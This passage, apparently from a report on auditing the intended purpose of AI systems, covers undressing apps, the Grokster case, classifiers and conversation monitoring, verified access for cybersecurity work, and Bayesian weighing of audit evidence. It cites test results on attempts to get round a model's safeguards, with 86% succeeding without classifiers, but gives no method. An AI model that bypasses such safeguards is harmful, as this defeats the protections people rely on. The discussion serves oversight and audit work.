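In the same follow-up, the testers searched both stores for seven terms, including "nudify" and "face swap", and tried the top ten results for each. Of the apps they found, 18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could digitally undress women. An app's appearance in a search for "nudify" is weak evidence of its developer's purpose, because the developer may not control how the store ranks it. Adverts are better evidence. Apple sells places in its search results by relevance and bidding, and Google matches adverts to keywords that advertisers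 choose. If an authority obtained records of those bids and keywords and found that a developer had paid for the word "undress", the developer would have trouble claiming that its app was a dress-up game.

Sometimes auditors don't need to infer the purpose. An app that Google's store advertised in its search results had a template called "AI remove clothes", with instructions to upload a photo of a real person. By contrast, a developer in Tokyo whose chat app used Grok to make images said he had had "no idea" it could produce such extreme content. That may well be true, because a small company can sell a capability it bought from someone else without testing it.

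The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported that by June 2026, searches that had returned undressing apps in both stores in March no longer did.

### Websites that link to a tool

The institute's 181 sites together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. For the ten most popular, about half the visits were direct, a quarter came from unpaid search results and 16% came from links on other websites.

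Those other websites are difficult to use as evidence because the tool's provider may not have written them. Articles about the best undressing tools also recommended general photo editors that were not primarily intended for undressing, although they seemed to lack safeguards against it. An auditor who treated such an article as a photo editor's own advertising would be attributing someone else's claims to its developer.

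Shultz and colleagues searched for members of the European Parliament and, for 22 of them, found "gateway" pages that placed a link to an undressing tool next to the politician's biography or portrait. Whoever made such a page plainly wanted visitors to use the tool on that politician. Whether the tool's operator also wanted this depends on the operator's relationship with the page's maker.

Commission payments can reveal that relationship. Eight of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied had affiliate programmes, and those that disclosed their terms paid 25% to 50% of the revenue from each new customer. Affiliate programmes usually track which link brought each customer, so the operator's accounts may show that it paid the owner of a gateway page and for how many customers. If the operator knew what the page looked like and kept paying, an authority could reasonably treat the page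 as part of the operator's own marketing.

The operator is unlikely to volunteer those accounts, but other companies also hold records. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists 11 kinds of technology that help people make, spread, find or profit from such images, including app stores, search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors. The list is meant for people planning interventions, but auditors can also use it to decide which companies to ask for records. Login services belong on the list too, since 12 of the 20 sites let customers sign in with a Google account.

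### Objective intent in American law

A seller's denial has less force where the legal test is *objective intent*, meaning the intent that an outsider would infer from the evidence. The American rule for medical devices, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), accepts as evidence what the responsible people say, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution. This is broader than the European Commission's list for the AI Act, which includes only documents and statements.

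Some commenters wanted regulators to rely only or mainly on promotional claims, and several argued that the broader rule violated constitutional rights. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused when it revised the rule in 2021. It explained that sellers could otherwise hide their intent by leaving out a claim or adding a false disclaimer, and it cited decades of cases in which they had tried:

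| What the seller said | Evidence of a different purpose |
|---|---|
| The product was "incense" and "not for drug use" | The overall circumstances showed that the seller meant it as a substitute for cocaine |
| Nothing, as the balloons of laughing gas had no label | The sellers offered them in the car park of a rock concert |
| The imported goods were tea, coffee and beauty products | They contained the active ingredients of prescription drugs |
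| The website did not mention how much of a psychoactive substance the product contained | The importer had deleted those references |

In the laughing gas case, the court reasoned that the missing label might even strengthen the case against the sellers, because the buyers could tell from the setting what they were getting. The deleted references are a useful precedent for auditors, who can compare a company's website with archived copies. If the emotion company removed a page about call centres in the month the EU ban took effect, auditors could check its invoices to see whether it had stopped selling to them or had only stopped mentioning them.

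The American approach would also help with the seller whose documents mention no prohibited use but that sells to call centres anyway. In a case about surgeons' gloves, the court treated who bought the product, and what they did with it, as evidence of its intended use. An authority that could use this approach against the emotion-recognition company would start with its customer list.

However, if a device is already lawfully on the market, the rule doesn't let regulators conclude that its maker intends an unapproved use solely because the maker knows doctors use it that way. Doctors often have good reasons for such uses, and a maker held responsible for all of them might stop asking how customers use its device.

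### The file-sharing case

The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about software in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. The programs worked equally well for public-domain works and pirated songs. The two companies relied on an earlier decision in which the Court had protected the maker of video recorders, whose customers mainly recorded programmes to watch later.

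They lost unanimously. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the product has lawful uses. Three features of the evidence stood out for the Court:

- **The customers they sought.** Both companies pursued the former users of Napster, a service that copyright holders had sued. One proposed StreamCast advert asked, "When the lights went off at Napster ... where did the users go?" Grokster put codes in its website so that people searching for Napster would find it.
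- **The missing filter.** Neither company tried to stop users from sharing copyrighted files. StreamCast even blocked the internet addresses of organisations that it thought were monitoring this.
- **The way they made money.** Both sold advertising, so they earned more the more people used the software, and most of that use was infringing. The Court added that this would not have been enough by itself.

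The case also required proof that users had infringed copyright, and the evidence of this was plentiful. Knowledge of infringement alone would not have made the companies liable, nor would ordinary technical support or updates, according to the headnotes in the Supreme Court Reporter.

A company that had offered the same program to university libraries, without the Napster adverts, would have had a much better defence, even though an engineer would have found no difference between the two products. The decisive evidence came from emails, draft adverts and a kit for advertisers. The film studios obtained most of these only because the lawsuit forced the companies to hand over documents. An auditor who could not compel disclosure would still have had considerable evidence from the public marketing and the missing filter.

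The decision concerns copyright and doesn't determine how courts will interpret AI rules, but the same three kinds of evidence are easy to apply to AI systems. For an undressing app, they would be the keywords the developer bought, the safeguards it left out and the features it charged for.

### What requests reveal

Grokster and StreamCast could not see which files people copied. But a company that runs an AI model on its own servers receives every request, so it may have direct evidence of what its users want.

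Outsiders could also see the public requests made to Grok. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts, dated between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Over 15,000 of them came in March, when Grok seemed to have stopped complying. Many users' purposes are obvious from their wording. The posts are much weaker evidence of what xAI wanted, although a provider that has received that many requests for a misuse cannot call it unforeseeable.

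Most requests to AI systems are private, and there are too many for people to read. Companies therefore use classifiers, which are smaller or specialised models that score each request or answer. In early 2025 Anthropic published tests of classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Out of about 10,000 artificial attempts to get round the model's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. These are error rates for recognising dangerous content and don't measure how often a classifier misjudges a person's reason for asking.

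Companies can also look for patterns across many conversations, using systems such as Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation without the private details, software groups similar summaries, and the model describes each group. Analysts see the descriptions but not the messages. Anthropic reported that it had used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

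An account's history can reveal more than any single message. Suppose someone sends a model the code of a login page and asks, "How could someone get past this without a password?" The programmer who wrote the page might ask this in order to repair it, and a thief who has copied the code might use exactly the same words. A classifier that reads only the message cannot tell them apart, and the same limit applies to identical copies of a program. If 2% of the people who send this question are thieves, a company that refuses to answer it turns away 49 honest programmers for every thief.

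The next messages may help distinguish the programmer from the thief. The programmer will probably ask for a corrected version and a test to confirm that it works, while the thief may ask how to run the attack on someone else's website. But a careful thief can also ask for the correction, or stop after the first answer.

### Verified access for security work

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic began to check who was asking their models for help with cybersecurity. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February, and Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April. One reason OpenAI gave was that someone who asks a model to find weaknesses in code may want to fix them or exploit them. As the models became better at this work, strict refusal rules hindered defenders, while loose rules helped attackers.

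Under OpenAI's programme, individuals verify their identity and companies can request access for a whole team. Anthropic takes applications from security professionals for work such as looking for vulnerabilities and testing networks with permission. Accepted users get fewer refusals but must still follow rules on use. OpenAI forbids them to steal data or test systems without authorisation.

By running these programmes, the companies concede that they often can't judge a request's purpose from its text alone. They now also collect information about the user, as export officials do about a buyer, and it has the same weakness. An identity check establishes who someone is and perhaps where they work, but not whose login page they have pasted into the chat. Like a licence for Cobalt Strike, it doesn't show that a network's owner has agreed to a test. Verification probably still deters some misuse,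 because people behave more carefully when a company knows their names, and it gives investigators somewhere to start if something goes wrong.

### The dispute over military use

A provider may be unable to tell how a customer uses its models, even when it knows exactly who the customer is. This became a public issue in early 2026, when Anthropic and the US defence department disagreed over limits on the use of Anthropic's models. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

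Officials said the department, as the user, was responsible for checking that its use was legal. When the dispute reached court, the government also argued that Anthropic might disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that once a model runs on an isolated government network, the company can't see what users type, alter the model or switch it off.

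If that is right, Anthropic could not itself have verified that users on such a network were complying with its limits. It would have had to rely on the department's word or on inspectors with security clearance. The limits might still have had some effect, since a model can be trained to refuse certain requests wherever it runs and officials may hesitate to break a contract. But neither would have let the company detect a violation.

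### Use that leaves no record, and records that do harm

Models that people run on their own computers create a similar gap on a far larger scale. Hawkins and colleagues counted nearly 15 million downloads of "Celebrity" models but could not count the images people made with them, which might range from none to thousands per download.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 sexual AI images and videos of real people posted on the forum 4chan. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies of undressing platforms and model repositories. An auditor who looked only at the "Celebrity" pages on Civitai would have missed most of these people. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a classmate's photographs doesn't need to publish it, so they never have to name or tag it.

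A company's records can also leave out the end users when it sells through a reseller. Five of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied sold access to their models through a programming interface, so that other businesses could offer the service under their own names. The site's logs may then show a reseller as one busy customer, while the reseller knows who the users are.

More logging would close some of these gaps, but it would put the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong at risk. The seller of the emotion software might have to keep video of therapy sessions to prove from its logs that a clinic uses the software only on patients. An undressing site's logs may contain the photograph of every victim, which a thief could use for blackmail. Two of the sites that Gibson and colleagues examined charged customers for deleting their history. The researchers could open an account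 on 17 of the sites, but only one let them delete the account.

An auditor can often work with less data. The emotion company could record which screens a customer opens and how often, without keeping any faces or scores. From that record alone, an auditor could see that managers at a call centre open the ranking of agents every morning.

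## Combining the evidence and wording the finding

By this stage, the auditor of the emotion company may have its code, its adapter, some test results, a customer list and a record of the screens that a call centre's managers open each morning. These range from irrelevant to nearly conclusive as evidence of a customer's purpose. Forensic scientists have a standard way to weigh evidence that varies this much in strength, which also helps an auditor avoid counting the same fact twice.

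### Odds and likelihood ratios

The auditor starts from the base rate, which here is the share of customers who use the software for a prohibited purpose. Suppose it is 30%. The *prior odds* that a particular customer is one of them are then 3 to 7. Each piece of evidence has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the purpose is prohibited than if it is lawful. The auditor multiplies the two:

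odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

All the figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Evidence about a customer | Share of prohibited users | Share of lawful users | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs the standard code and weights | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| It turned down the training for therapists | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| It signed the contract as an employer outside health care | 80% | 8% | 10 |
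| It feeds emotion scores into staff appraisals | 40% | 0.4% | 100 |

Every customer has the same code and weights, so finding them leaves the odds at 3 to 7, consistent with the error limit for identical copies. Turning down the training raises the odds to 9 to 7, a probability of 56%. The contract raises them to 30 to 7 (81%), and the appraisal feed to 300 to 7 (98%). Some doubt remains because a clinic might appraise its therapists by their patients' moods.

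Weak evidence can add up. Four independent facts with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 81, nearly as high as that of the appraisal feed. Failing to find something is also evidence and has its own ratio. If the auditor looks for an appraisal feed and there is none, the ratio is 60% divided by 99.6%, or about 0.6. The probability falls only from 30% to 21%, because most prohibited users in this example have no such feed either.

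The ratio also depends on which lawful explanation the auditor compares with the prohibited one. If a call centre says it analyses only its callers' voices, its contract no longer helps distinguish the two explanations, since it would have signed the same contract in either case. A log of scores for the agents' faces would still be strong evidence of the prohibited use. The auditor should therefore ask for the customer's explanation before assigning any ratios.

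Real auditors will seldom have figures like those in the table. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), an expert with good data reports a number, and one with limited data reports an order of magnitude. An expert who relies on experience alone uses words and warns that other experts may disagree. For a ratio in the tens, the guidance recommends saying that the observations are "more probable" on one account than on the other, and for a ratio in the hundreds, "much more probable". Below about 3, the expert reports that the observations do not help to decide between the accounts. AI auditors mostly rely on experience alone, so they should use words too.

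The same guidance asks experts to estimate, before they begin, the likelihood ratio for each possible result. If the ratio would be close to 1 for every result, they should tell the client that the method cannot answer the question. If an authority asks an auditor to identify customers who use a model unlawfully by reading its weights, the auditor should say before starting that this method cannot identify them.

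The auditor should also keep the likelihood ratio separate from the final probability. If the prior odds that the customer is breaking the law are 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 100 raises the probability to only about 9%. Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy to conclude from the ratio alone that the customer is probably breaking the law. In the framework that *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) examines, the prior is the decision-maker's own and comes from information separate from the evidence. So the auditor reports how strongly the evidence favours one account over another, and the authority combines that with everything else it knows.

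### Evidence that shares a source

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the system's purpose. Suppose ten websites report that a call centre tracks its agents' moods, and each report alone has a ratio of 2. If the reports are independent, their combined ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which raises the probability from 30% to 99.8%. If all ten repeat the same anonymous post, they count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2, which raises the probability only to 46%.

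The overlap can be harder to notice. A call centre has little use for a course for therapists. If 70% of employers outside health care refuse the training, whether or not their use of the software is lawful, the refusal adds no evidence once the auditor has seen the employer's contract, and the probability stays at 81%. An auditor who multiplies the ratios for the contract (10) and the refusal (3) gets 30, and wrongly raises the probability to 93%.

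The correct rule for two pieces of evidence, *E*₁ and *E*₂, is

ratio for both = ratio for *E*₁ × P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, prohibited) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, lawful),

where P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, prohibited) is the probability of *E*₂ among prohibited users for whom *E*₁ is true. Suppose that, among the customers with an employer's contract, 45% of prohibited users and 1.5% of lawful ones feed scores into appraisals. The feed is then worth 30 instead of 100, and the two together are worth 300 instead of 1,000. That is still very strong evidence, at 99.2%.

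When many items of evidence are related, auditors can draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which facts influence which others. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) describes how investigators use such networks to calculate a likelihood ratio for several types of evidence at once. Even without any calculation, a sketch with arrows from one sales brochure to the website, the model card and the technical file would help the auditor see that these three documents are not independent evidence.

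### Screening 100,000 models

Base rates matter most when an authority checks many products and few are prohibited. Suppose it scans 100,000 downloadable image models to find those built to undress people, which make up 0.5% of the total. Its detector catches 95% of the prohibited models and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones.

| | Prohibited | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 1,990 | 2,465 |
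| Not flagged | 25 | 97,510 | 97,535 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 475 of the 2,465 flags are right, or about 19%. The detector is reasonably good, with a likelihood ratio of 95% / 2% = 47.5 for a flag. But the prior odds were 1 to 199, so the odds that a flagged model is prohibited are still only roughly 1 to 4. If 5% of the models were prohibited, about 71% of the same detector's flags would be right.

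The authority can't work out the base rate from the number of flags alone. A detector with a false alarm rate of 2.5% would produce about 2,500 flags in a collection of 100,000 models even if none were prohibited. To estimate the base rate, somebody has to examine a random sample of the collection by hand, including models the detector didn't flag.

The screen is still useful if it is used only to choose which models people review next. Reviewers will find 475 prohibited models among the 2,465 flagged, compared with about 12 in a random sample of the same size. The screen would be a poor basis for automatic removal, which would take down about four lawful models for every prohibited one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends a similar division of labour for automated tests of language models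 in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Such tests can serve as a screen alongside periodic human review, and evaluators should check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

A second detector with the same error rates would leave about 451 prohibited and 40 lawful models flagged, so 92% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If their developers trained both on the same examples, the second may well flag most of the 1,990 lawful models again.

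### How certain an authority has to be

Whether 19% is enough depends on what the authority wants to do. Let *a* be the harm of acting against someone who did nothing wrong, and *b* the harm of failing to act against someone who did. Acting causes less expected harm when the probability of a violation is above

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

A first inquiry takes a lawful company some time and paperwork. If missing a violation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary inquiry, an inquiry is justified when the probability of a violation is above 1/11, or about 9%. A flag from the screen raises the probability above that threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If convicting an innocent person is 20 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, it is about 95%. This formula helps explain why courts' standards of proof differ, although courts do not use it to set them.

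An authority usually needs only a reasonable suspicion to open an inquiry. Standards for administrative fines vary. English civil courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not, while EU courts that review cartel fines expect precise and consistent evidence and give the company the benefit of any doubt. Courts might well apply the stricter standard to AI Act fines of up to 35 million euros. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, including, for some offences, proof of what a particular person knew or intended.

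On the numbers alone, the contract in the example passes the 50% mark, but it would still be a bad reason for a fine. It shows what kind of customer the call centre is but not what it did, and an authority that fined every customer with such a contract would wrongly fine 19% of them. A lawful call centre could have avoided the fine only by buying a different product. The authority can demand logs or visit the building, so it has little excuse for relying on the contract alone.

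### What each kind of access can establish

The table assumes that the files and records are genuine and that the auditor examined the version customers actually run.

| What the auditor has | Can confirm | Can only make likely | Stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | What the tested version produced, and how often | How it responds to similar requests; that its safeguards are weak | Why anyone built it; what its customers do with it |
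| Weights | The model's size; whether two customers hold the same file; how that file behaves in tests | The broad subject of the fine-tuning data; some hidden tendencies | The developer's plans; safeguards that run elsewhere; the user |
| Code and data | Which functions exist, where they can send results, and what the labels are | Which customers the developers had in mind | Whether anyone uses those functions; what the company left out |
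| Business records | What the company promised, to whom it sold, and what they paid for | That it knew of a prohibited use or wanted it | What each customer did after delivery |
| Live logs | Which functions an account used in the logged period, and where the results went | Why the user did it | Use outside the logged system or period |

An auditor mainly needs business records when a ban depends on the system's intended purpose, and logs or a site visit when it depends on what a deployer did.

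More access also doesn't necessarily show auditors what the customer does with the system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At the lowest level, auditors have a few weeks, black-box access and a limited set of internal documents, and they rely heavily on what the company tells them. They may find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. At the highest, several teams monitor the company continuously and aim to rule out any significant deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only the lowest level immediately achievable. Even an audit of the emotion company at the highest level would establish only what the seller does and knows, and would not cover a call centre that runs its own copy.

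### Wording the finding

Accountants have long had to write conclusions about things they could only partly check. Many follow rules set by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* distinguishes two levels of assurance. After thorough work, the auditor gives *reasonable assurance* by stating a positive opinion, such as that the company has complied with a certain law in all material respects. After less work, the auditor gives *limited assurance* in a negative form, stating that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company has not complied. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, stresses that even reasonable assurance leaves some risk of a wrong conclusion.

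An auditor who could not get enough evidence cannot use the negative form instead. Under the IAASB's rules, the auditor must then qualify the conclusion ("except for" the part in doubt), decline to give one, or withdraw. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes model reports for auditors who decline to conclude or reach an adverse conclusion.

EU law already applies similar ideas to large online platforms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach a separate conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each of a platform's obligations. Each conclusion requires a "high but not absolute" level of assurance, and auditors who cannot reach that level must explain why. An auditor of the emotion company could likewise conclude that the product infers emotions from biometric data, and explain why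 they could not reach a conclusion on where customers use it.

Suppose the auditor has read the code and checked some customers' settings. This sentence claims too much:

> We confirm that customers use the software only for therapy.

A defensible version is longer:

> We examined version 4.2 of the software, which the company gave us on 3 November 2026, and the settings of 12 of its 40 customers on that date. We chose the 12 at random. We found no code that sends emotion scores to staff records, and none of the 12 had connected the software to a personnel system. The company withheld its sales correspondence, and we saw no usage logs. We reach no conclusion on how customers use the software.

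A reader can use the sample size to judge this finding. If four of the 40 customers had made such a connection, a random sample of 12 would miss all four about 22% of the time. The words "we found no code" also matter. The Forensic Science Regulator treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, but says that "None of the material was present" may not be.

A finding against a customer needs the same care. An auditor with logs could write that the software scored the faces of 212 agents in September 2026 and sent the scores to their appraisal files, and that these records are much more probable if the call centre was monitoring its staff than if it was analysing only callers. The auditor should not write that the call centre "illegally spies on its staff", because the authority or a court decides whether this use breaches Article 5(1)(f). The auditor should also avoid the phrase "consistent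 with", because every copy of the emotion company's code, including the clinic's, is consistent with staff monitoring. The Regulator warns against the phrase where an expert has only one side's account.

Sometimes the fairest finding is that a company has not adequately supported its claim, which is different from finding the claim false. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR (2026) did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion", partly because a staff survey it relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. An auditor could likewise report that the emotion company's evidence for "therapy only" is just its own brochure, without asserting that the claim is untrue.

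Readers also need to know what the auditor did not see and who decided that. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents inside four large developers and includes the exact dates of the assessment and a statement on redactions. METR admits that any of the companies could have left the exercise without public notice, and that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Such admissions make a report less impressive but more useful, because a reader who knows that companies could leave quietly will not take a company's absence from the report as a good sign.

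Withheld evidence is evidence, though often weak. The IAASB says auditors should weigh a refusal to provide a requested statement. But lawful companies also keep sales correspondence secret, so the likelihood ratio of a refusal to share it may be close to 1. A refusal to confirm in writing that the company has no customers outside health care would be stronger evidence, because a lawful company would have less reason to refuse.

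### When a clean report misleads

A company that pays for an audit will probably advertise the result. Suppose the emotion company puts "independently audited" on its home page, and a call centre truthfully tells its staff that it runs the exact version the auditor examined. If the auditor looked only at the code and weights, the clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the call centre's purpose, so it should not reassure anyone about that purpose.

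Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem at large AI developers, where a favourable finding about one product can be true but mislead people who apply it to the whole company. For a purpose audit, the simplest precaution is to state the exclusion in the same sentence as the favourable finding, because companies rarely quote appendices. The auditor can also control how the company uses the result. Under the IAASB's rules, accountants may not report with a symbol unless readers can easily get a written report. A badge on the emotion company's site should therefore link to the full finding.

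Even an accurate finding goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when an important condition changes. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review. For software, a monitoring tool can at least detect that a file or setting has changed.

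An operator can change what a system is used for without changing any of its files. A clinic that passed an audit in March can turn one camera towards its receptionists in April, and every hash, setting and version number will still match the auditor's record. Nobody can then rely on the finding for April, although it remains true of March. The auditor should therefore write the use into the conditions, for example that the finding lapses if the clinic analyses anyone other than patients, and require the clinic to report such a change. A clinic that breaks the rule on purpose is unlikely to report it, so the auditor also needs fresh logs or another visit.
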